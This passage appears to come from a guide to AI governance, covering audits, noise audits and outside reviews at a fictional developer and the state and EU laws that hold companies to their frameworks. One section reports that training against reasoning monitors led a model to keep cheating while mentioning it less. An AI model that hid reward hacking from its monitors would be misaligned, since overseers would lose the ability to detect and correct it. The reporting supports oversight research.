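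The reviewer should pick the files instead of the team, and only after the period has ended. A clean file doesn't prove that the safeguard worked. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax, the credit-rating company, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but had left known weaknesses in its software unpatched. So the reviewer should rerun the filter test for a few of the 59 files and check whether the results match those on record.

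### When every file looks right

Some rules cover work that produces no separate record of each decision, such as training models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of cheating, such as a plan to fool the test instead of doing the task. If training penalises a model for writing down these plans, it may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. A developer may therefore forbid its teams from giving the reasoning to the system that scores the model in training.

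Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives figures for this effect from an existing small training run, which Google did not use for any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

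In a comparable run where the scoring system had no access to the model's reasoning, the reasoning still mentioned cheating about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the mentions to stop.

A reviewer who judged the first run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

Anthropic accidentally risked the same effect in several of its main models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the written reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. Anthropic traced it to tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science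 and engineering problems.

According to the post, somebody could probably have caught this by looking at 100 random examples of what the scoring system received. If 8% of examples are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. Sampling each kind of task separately would also have shown where the fault was. But whoever reads the examples has to know what to look for, and the error may have happened because nobody had told the people building the tasks that the reasoning was off limits.

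Random samples would not have caught an earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. A sample of 100 episodes would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance would have required about 30,000 episodes. For errors this rare, the post suggests an automatic test that changes only the written reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the scoring system is receiving information it shouldn't. The post estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

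It is less clear how much harm the error did. One commenter argued that it hardly mattered for these tasks, because the score would depend on whether the model completed the work, not on its reasoning. Others replied that the scoring system might well have marked down a model that announced it was going to cheat. Anthropic also did not rely much on written reasoning when it argued that its models were safe. Still, a company that breaks one of its own rules for several models in a row without noticing may be breaking others too.

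### Comparing the teams

Once Fennick has a complete list of launches and has corrected the scope decisions, it can compare the teams' exception rates. Last year the API team got 2 exceptions in 40 launches (5%), and the consumer assistant team got 11 in 45 (24%). If both teams had the same chance of getting an exception, a gap this large would appear less than 2% of the time. The API team's engineers have noticed the gap and think the chief risk officer favours the consumer assistant team.

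But the two teams launch different things. Most of the API team's launches are small technical changes, while the assistant team often gives the public new abilities. Splitting the launches by risk changes the picture:

| | API team | Consumer assistant team |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk launches | 1 exception in 36 (3%) | 0 in 10 (0%) |
| High-risk launches | 1 in 4 (25%) | 11 in 35 (31%) |
| All launches | 2 in 40 (5%) | 11 in 45 (24%) |

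Most of the gap in exceptions disappears after accounting for risk, because the assistant team has more high-risk launches. Across both teams, about 2% of low-risk launches and 31% of high-risk ones got an exception. If these rates had applied to each team, the API team would have received 2.0 exceptions and the assistant team 11.0, almost exactly what they received.

This removes the evidence of favouritism, but it doesn't prove that the teams get equal treatment. The API team had only four high-risk launches, and one exception in four is consistent with a true exception rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The chief risk officer could be twice as strict or twice as lenient with the API team as with the assistant team without the table showing it. To reliably tell a true rate of 25% from one of 31%, Fennick would need more than 750 high-risk launches from each team, which would take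 the API team nearly two centuries at four a year.

With numbers this small, Fennick will learn more from reading all 13 exceptions than from comparing percentages. A reader can see whether the API team's single high-risk exception needed a stronger substitute safeguard than the assistant team's 11 did. The reader should also look at the requests that Fennick refused and at how long each team waited for an answer. Two teams that get exceptions at the same rate are still treated differently if one waits two days and the other waits three weeks.

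If Fennick splits launches into enough categories, every launch becomes unique and any gap can be explained away, so it should choose the categories before it looks at the results. The categories should also be based on factors relevant to the rule. If the risk staff divided launches by "strategic importance", the gap might vanish because important products get more exceptions, and the comparison would then miss the favouritism it was meant to find.

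The risk labels could also be wrong. Suppose the API team decides which of its own launches are low-risk. If it labels a dangerous launch low-risk, it avoids the stricter rules without having to ask for an exception. Repeated mislabeling would make the team's record look excellent, so someone outside the team has to check the labels.

The 31% is a problem too, even if it is the same for everyone. A rule that is not applied in almost a third of high-risk launches is probably either badly written or badly enforced.

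### Giving reviewers the same cases

Even without favouritism, a team's result may depend on who reviews its case. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their book of that name (2021), and describe how an insurance company measured it. The company's executives wrote realistic cases, and dozens of its underwriters, the employees who set premiums, priced them independently. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the typical difference was 55%. If one underwriter asked for $9,500, another would typically ask for about $16,700, rather than the $10,500 the executives expected.

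The underwriters worked for the same company under the same rules and had no reason to favour anyone. They had probably never learned how much they disagreed, because normally only one of them saw each case. An AI developer's reviewers are in the same position, with less experience to guide them.

Fennick can run its own noise audit of the risk labels. It draws 100 of last year's launches at random and removes the team names, deadlines and original labels. Two panels then decide separately whether each launch was high-risk. Some reviewers will recognise a famous launch anyway, and Fennick should leave those launches out.

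Suppose both panels say yes to 20 of 100 launches and no to 60. They disagree about the other 20, with each panel saying yes to 10 that the other says no to, so they agree on 80%. Two panels that guessed would also agree often, because most launches are low-risk and each panel usually says no. Each says yes 30% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes to 9% of the launches and both say no to 49%, and agree on 58%.

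Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the panels agreed no more often than they would by chance. Researchers often call 0.52 "moderate", though that label is only a convention. With 100 cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.71. Of the 30 launches that the first panel called high-risk, the second panel would have let 10 through under the weaker rules. A team with a risky launch therefore has a one in three chance that a different panel would have asked much less of it.

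Kappa can mislead when almost all the answers are the same. If both panels said yes to 1 launch and no to 89, and disagreed on the other 10, with each panel saying yes to 5 of them, they would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.11. With so few high-risk launches, the audit would provide very little evidence of how well the panels recognise one. Fennick could include more borderline cases on purpose, as long as it doesn't compare the resulting kappa with one from an ordinary year.

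Kappa also doesn't show which way the panels differ. Suppose that in all 20 disputed cases, the first panel said yes and the second said no. The first panel would then be calling 40 launches high-risk and the second only 20, yet kappa would rise slightly, to 0.55. The report should always give the number of yes answers from each panel, because a strict panel and a lenient one need to agree on a standard, whereas panels that disagree at random probably need a clearer rule.

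A blind audit cannot detect favouritism by itself, because reviewers can't favour a team whose name they can't see. To detect it, Fennick has to compare the blind verdicts with the original labels. Suppose both panels call four of the API team's launches high-risk that the team had labelled low-risk, and none of the four had an exception. The API team's record on high-risk launches then changes from 1 exception in 4 to 1 in 8, and part of the gap with the assistant team returns. The numbers are still too small to prove favouritism, but the four launches went out under the weaker rules and now need the stricter tests.

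The original reviewers may object, sometimes correctly, that they knew things the panels didn't, such as an engineer's informal explanation of why a change was harmless. If that explanation decided the matter, it belonged in the file, where another team with the same kind of change could have relied on it too.

The 20 launches on which the panels disagreed are worth discussing in a meeting. If 14 of them involve new tools for existing users, the definition of "high-risk" probably has a gap, and one added sentence could settle most such cases in future. Fennick can test this by adding the sentence and giving both panels a new set of launches.

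## Internal audit and outside review of compliance

Fennick's risk staff compared the teams' records, but they had also chosen the tests, written many of the rules and approved many of the launches. If their standards had slipped, they would probably be among the last to notice. Someone outside the department has to check its work and report the findings to the board.

Internal audits and outside reviews provide assurance, which means that people independent of the work use evidence to report whether a company's controls are sound and followed. Internal auditors are employees, but they answer to the board.

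### What auditors add to a safety team

Internal auditors check whether the safety team's methods work and whether everyone uses them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives four reasons why a developer's own tests might mislead it. The developer may never test for some dangerous abilities. Results from the laboratory may not hold in the real world. The people running the tests often built the model and want to release it. And most tests record what a model does but not why, so they would miss abilities that a model had learned to hide.

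Suppose Fennick's auditors ask biologists who have never worked with the company to write 1,000 new dangerous requests. The filter lets through 4 of the 1,000 requests in the usual test, but 22 of the new ones. The auditors find out that engineers had been using each failed request to improve the filter, which is now very good at blocking those particular requests. Nobody broke a rule, and a reviewer could have read every release file without finding anything wrong. (These figures, like all of Fennick's, are illustrative.)

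Schuett also argues that directors need information that hasn't passed through the executives they oversee, and that auditors can receive reports from worried employees. Fennick's head of audit already receives such reports.

Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also accepts that auditors cause delays, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that very few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

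On delay, he answers that rushing is expensive too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This only partly answers the concern, because a filter can be dangerously weak for years without embarrassing anyone. On influence, he recommends using outside reviewers to complement internal audit. The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem, since auditors who can't judge a biology test will tend to check only whether someone signed the form.

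### Models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues divide what auditors could examine into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters, refusals | Fast, because models and attacks keep changing | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response, protection against theft | Moderately fast | Medium |
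| Governance | Who makes decisions, board oversight, release gates, escalation | Slowly | Low |

Gomez and colleagues warn that governance can look sound while technical controls fail, as at Equifax, which had the right policies but unpatched software. They also cite audits related to Boeing's 737 MAX that found staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. A company may still be tempted to do only governance audits, because they are the cheapest and meet the least resistance.

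Fennick's emergency stop could fail in the same way. A governance auditor would find a clear policy, a named engineer on duty and records of ten successful drills. A system auditor would ask the engineer to use the switch on an ordinary day, and might discover that agents on some servers keep running because Fennick rented those servers after the last drill.

The other levels miss problems too. A working switch doesn't show that the chief executive was right to approve the model, and a good filter doesn't stop a thief from copying the model and running it without the filter. Fennick needs all three kinds of audit, but not equally often.

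### How often, and by whom

Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year and their low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so the findings of a yearly audit could be three releases old by the next audit. They consider a yearly cycle adequate for governance and stable systems, and suggest auditing models more often where the risk is high or changing fast. After an incident, auditors can carry out a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Software can check logs and access rights continuously, but the software also has to be audited.

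Fennick's plan for a year might look like this:

| Audit | Times a year | Person-weeks each time | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions, approvals and escalation | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Access, monitoring and emergency stop | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Laboratory and filter tests | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Unscheduled reviews after incidents | 2 | 14 | 28 |
| Total | | | 124 |

If each auditor works 42 weeks a year, three auditors have 126 person-weeks, so a third incident would force them to drop other work. The model tests take just over half of that time. Auditing the tests once a year would save 48 person-weeks, more than one auditor works in a year, but the head of audit could have learned of the weak filter up to nine months later. The teams also lose time to interviews and requests for documents. Gomez and colleagues think this burden limits how often audits can happen as much as the number of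 auditors does.

Employees make good auditors because they know the company's systems and can review secrets without those secrets leaving the company. But outsiders may not trust them, and an engineer who moves into audit should not review controls she recently designed. A company that hires an outside firm for all its internal auditing gets experienced auditors quickly, but it has to share more secrets, and the firm may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then used a mix of employees and outsiders, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

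Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. That would suit Fennick, whose three auditors probably can't judge a test about pathogens but could hire two biologists for six weeks. The head of audit should choose the biologists, rather than the chief risk officer, whose staff wrote the test.

### What auditors may see

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the evidence into four types, which Gomez and colleagues also use:

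- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes;
- procedural, such as manuals, internal reports and approval emails;
- operational, such as staff interviews, incident records and watching people work;
- technical, such as test results, system logs, code and the model itself.

With only the first two kinds of evidence, an auditor can judge whether a rule exists and makes sense, but can't be confident that people follow it. Technical evidence is the most convincing kind, but leaking it would also be the most dangerous.

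A company can give outside reviewers partial access. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, access to the written reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR used documents, not the model itself, to review OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous.

An auditor's conclusion should reflect how much access the auditor had. "We tested the switch and it works" is a much stronger statement than "we saw nothing to suggest that the switch doesn't work", but a director who reads quickly may miss the difference. Gomez and colleagues want auditors who lack the necessary access to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

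### What the board should receive

Fennick's directors already get figures from the chief risk officer. The auditors should tell them whether to believe those figures. The main part of a quarterly audit report could fit on one page:

| Question | Auditors' answer | Evidence | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every launch pass the biology test first? | No. Three of the research agents team's nine launches skipped it | The release register and the computing bills | Launches missing from both |
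| Does the filter meet the limit of 5 in 1,000? | No. It let through 22 of 1,000 new requests | A new test by outside biologists | How it performs against a long, determined attack |
| Does the emergency stop work? | Partly. It missed some rented servers | An unannounced drill | Whether it works during a wider network failure |
| Do serious alerts get an answer within 30 minutes? | Usually. One in a sample of 59 took four hours | Monitoring logs | Incidents that the monitor never flagged |

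The report should also list every overdue repair and who is responsible for it, as well as every request for information that an executive refused. If management disputes a finding, the directors should get both versions in the original words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that boards receive full, unredacted audit reports even when the public gets only a summary.

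The head of audit should meet the safety committee without executives present, and only the committee should be able to dismiss the head of audit or set their pay. At that meeting, the directors could ask what the auditors wanted to examine but couldn't, because the answer may be more useful than further satisfactory results.

### Outside reviews of compliance

A compliance review examines whether a company followed its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe. Fennick could follow every rule and still have a biology limit ten times too loose. A company can also improve its compliance by weakening its rules, so a reviewer should name the version of the framework that applied and list what has changed since the last review.

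Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer and find that none has every skill needed. The Big Four accounting firms know how to review compliance and protect secrets, but have little experience with frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but in 2025 had never done a compliance review. Law firms are good at interviewing people, and legal privilege may keep their findings confidential. That could help a company speak frankly to its reviewer, but also hide a bad result. A company could combine two kinds of firm to fill gaps in skills, but each firm may then assume that the other checked something when neither did.

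The reviewer also has to turn the framework into questions that can be answered. Grading each promise as written takes little effort, but grading a promise to "solicit feedback" this way depends heavily on the reviewer's opinion. Homewood and colleagues' more thorough methods break the promises down further.

One approach uses controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can check. Fennick's rule that every new filter needs a fresh test could become the three checks its reviewers make when they read a file: the date of the test, the version tested and the sign-off. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.

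The other method grades the maturity of a process from 1 (improvised) to 5 (excellent), with level 3 as a common target. It suits work such as forecasting when a model will become dangerous, where a yes-or-no answer would give little information. But a company could probably reach level 3 with a well-documented forecasting process whose forecasts are usually wrong.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three possible reviews.

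| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four types |
| Method | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| What outsiders learn | The public learns that a review took place | The public gets the overall result, and selected outsiders get a summary | The public gets a summary, and selected outsiders get detailed results |
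| If the company falls short | Nothing has to wait | Certain actions wait until a few key areas comply | Certain actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would miss most of the failures that matter. Board minutes would probably not have shown that Anthropic's tests in 2024 ran three days late, though internal reports might have. Only technical evidence would have shown that models' written reasoning was reaching the system that scored them. The minimalist review could also mislead people, since a customer who hears that an accounting firm reviewed a developer's compliance will probably assume that the developer passed. It may still be a reasonable start if the company commits to a date for the more ambitious version.

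Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have promised outside compliance reviews. In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic promised a review roughly every year. The reviewer would check whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of any such review. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered compliance with safety frameworks.

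A private review can still be useful, because staff may speak more openly if nobody will publish what they say. But outsiders can't tell whether the review happened. Anthropic could show that it did, without revealing any findings, by announcing the reviewer's name, the date and the version of the policy reviewed.

### How much confidence a review can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so readers can tell a quick look from a deep investigation. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

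| Level | Time and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; systems the company didn't mention; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release gate | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
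| 3 | Continuous, over several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Computing records rule out a secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4 | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm compliance, even if the company tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

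In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues regarded level 1 as the best that current practice achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 would be very difficult and level 4 was not yet feasible.

A lack of trust and a shortage of qualified auditors seem more likely than cost to hold back audits at large developers. A $1 million audit would equal 0.5% of the $200 million that Fennick spends each year running its models.

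A level 1 audit usually examines one system, so it is a poor way to check that a company treats its teams alike. If Fennick's assistant did well in such an audit, Fennick's customers would learn almost nothing about the research agents, or even about the API. Fennick should therefore name the audited product whenever it mentions the audit.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Fennick's release approvals already expire this way, because a changed model or filter no longer matches the fingerprint in the record. An auditor's certificate could use the same fingerprint.

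### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented outside reviews of a frontier developer. They mostly assess whether Anthropic's arguments about risk are convincing, not whether its staff followed the rules, so they don't replace the promised compliance review.

In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version and then a revision it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to publish something close to the revision, and promised to update its review if any differences materially affected its opinion. This promise is a good precaution, because a company could otherwise get a favourable review of one document and publish another.

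METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development was very low. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. A board that relied on the claim would have wanted to know this, although the finding does not mean the risk was high.

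The review published on October 20, 2026 covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that this risk was low because its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret and very unlikely to have severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment. It also argued that if it was wrong about the models' goals, its monitoring and other safeguards had a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe.

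In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, rather than the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

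An outside reviewer's reasons for agreeing that the risk is low matter more than the agreement itself. Anthropic's models become more capable with each generation, so limited ability is the reason most likely to stop applying. A board that read only "METR agrees that the risk is low" might relax just when it should be asking for better monitoring.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic was also less sure in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but in both the public version was more reassuring than the private one.

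The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the deeper access that the company has since given METR. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, the review would not reach level 2, where auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves.

METR has also reviewed several companies together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Reviews like this could make it easier to compare how developers manage internal use.

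### Scores from public documents

People without inside access can grade what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve safety frameworks and published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% but a company combining the best practices would score 75%. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk, G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25%, and the median was zero. Low governance scores are harder to excuse than low scores for measuring risk, because companies can copy governance practices from other industries without waiting for better science.

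*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded sixteen companies on how well they had kept voluntary promises to the US government. The rubric was detailed and counted only behaviour the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

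Such scores can be hard to interpret. In that last result, a zero might mean that a company protects its weights badly, or that it protects them well and doesn't want to reveal how to potential thieves. Scores also depend heavily on the questions asked. OpenAI scored 83% for its disclosed behaviour under one set of commitments, but no more than 34% when Stelling and colleagues compared its framework with practice in older high-risk industries.

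Fennick could raise its internal audit score by publishing two pages about its three auditors, without changing what the auditors do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and that scoring involves judgment.

So these scores measure disclosure much better than conduct. They still help reveal when a company weakens its promises, and a clear published promise gives a compliance reviewer something to check. But a developer that scores 30% is not necessarily safer than one that scores 20%.

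### Can a reviewer be independent?

Reviewers usually want their clients to hire them again, and a small firm may depend on one large developer for much of its income. Homewood and colleagues point out that reviewers also have a reputation to protect, so they have a reason to be honest. But a reviewer can lose a client immediately over a critical review, while it may take years for anyone to discover that a review was too generous. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditors and developers. For audits at level 3 and above, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay.

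Outside evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they review. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

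METR's record partly answers the concern that reviewers with friends at a company will go easy on it. In 2026 it published two reviews concluding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a reviewer under the company's influence would have been unlikely to do. Still, nobody can know whether a reviewer with no friends at the company would have been harsher. Few people have the right skills, and many of them know each other, so a strict ban on social ties might leave reviewers who are independent but don't understand the models.

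The objection about authority is stronger. A developer can end a voluntary arrangement when it dislikes the findings, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Fennick could make this harder with a two-year contract that only the board's safety committee may end early, and a clause that lets the reviewer announce publicly that it has ended. The reviewer still couldn't stop a release, but it could go directly to the directors, who have the power to stop one.

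Anthropic began its version of the arrangement in October. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. This access should produce much better evidence than reading a report, but six people who work beside Anthropic's staff for a year will probably come to like some of them. Replacing two of the six every few months would reduce the problem, but it would also remove people who have learned where to look.

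The reviewer's independence is of little use if employees are afraid to talk. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves because they fear retaliation, worry about confidentiality agreements or doubt that speaking up will change anything. OpenAI's dismissal of its technical contact for METR, whatever the reason, can only have made this worse. Private interviews can help, as can clear rules of the kind the dismissed researchers asked for.

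### Confidentiality and redaction

Companies have good reasons to fear leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They describe a case in which an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to Capital One, an American bank.

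Most of the precautions are familiar from banking and defence. Reviewers can work on the company's computers in a room they can't take documents out of, while software records every file they open. The company can split the work so that no single reviewer sees everything. These measures take time to set up, but without access to the company's systems, reviewers can do little more than comment on its paperwork.

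Redaction is harder, because the evidence that would convince the public may also help a competitor or an attacker. Anthropic's formal rights were a poor guide to how much readers would see. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes that did not affect its conclusions. For the November assessment of research acceleration, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence supporting them.

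METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still couldn't check the conclusions, but they knew roughly how much they were taking on trust.

Fennick could go a little further. Its contract could limit redactions to security details, personal data and trade secrets, and let a director who does not work for the company settle disputes. For each redaction, the reviewer would state publicly whether the hidden evidence made them more or less worried. That would rarely give away a secret, and people would notice if the company hid only the bad news.

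A company may also refuse to show the reviewer something. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should then draw an adverse inference unless the company has an adequate justification. If Fennick won't let its reviewer see the logs from the rented servers, the reviewer should state in its report that Fennick has failed to show that the emergency stop works on those servers, rather than leave them out.

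## Laws and agreements that hold companies to their own rules

An outside reviewer can report that Fennick's emergency stop doesn't reach the rented servers, but cannot make anyone fix it. If the executives and the board both ignore the report, someone else outside the company has to enforce Fennick's rules. Since January 2026, California has let its Attorney General sue the largest developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union sets its own duties, and the White House has accepted voluntary promises instead.

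### California

SB 53, the California law that protects some whistleblowers, is mainly about safety frameworks. Its strictest rules apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

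The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Several of them closely match the parts of Fennick's system:

- the thresholds that show a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow;
- how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally";
- how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
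- how it manages risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight;
- the internal governance practices that ensure all of this happens.

Fennick's research agents team could not validly argue to the Attorney General that its agents fall outside the law because they are for "internal use only". It might dispute whether 50 agents count as extensive use, since the Act does not define the term.

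The Act lets the company decide most of the content of its rules. Fennick could write that the chief risk officer approves every launch, or that each team approves its own. But once Fennick publishes a rule, it violates the Act if it departs from that rule, even if nobody gets hurt. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

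A large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. When it deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

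A company may still change its rules, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This requirement would not have prevented any of Anthropic's disputed revisions, which the company published with reasons. The Act also doesn't specify which version binds a company that loosens a rule, releases a model the next day and publishes the change three weeks later.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Even for the smallest company that the strictest rules cover, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. How a court counts violations therefore matters a lot. The Act does not settle whether Fennick would commit one violation or 11 by running an inadequate filter for 11 days.

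### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the law much closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same size thresholds as California's law and lists the same ten subjects, including internal governance.

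In New York, too, a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The state's attorney general may sue, but the Act gives private citizens no right to do so.

New York's law is stricter than California's in a few ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company also needs New York's agreement to report on its internal use less often than every three months.

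The biggest difference may be a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office at least every two years and pay its running costs. The office can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. This gives New York permanent staff who can learn how the companies work. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that California's Attorney General has been building similar expertise through an AI oversight programme.

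### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements.

The Code's Commitment 8 is about who is responsible for systemic risk, and it is much more specific than either American law. It asks a company to assign four jobs:

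| Job | Arrangement the Code regards as sufficient | At Fennick |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board's safety committee |
| Owning the risk and managing the response to incidents | Suitable executives, who may delegate parts of the work | The chief executive and the heads of the three teams |
| Supporting and monitoring the owners | An executive who does not also run research or product development | The chief risk officer |
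| Giving assurance that the process is adequate | An internal audit head or similar, with outside help where appropriate | The head of audit |

This is very close to the three lines model, with the board added. Under Commitment 8, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions about risk.

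OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for following the Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A different company in the group is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI's published framework does not explain how the directors of an Irish subsidiary would stop a release that executives in San Francisco had approved. The framework only summarizes what OpenAI has prepared for the EU, so the full version may be clearer.

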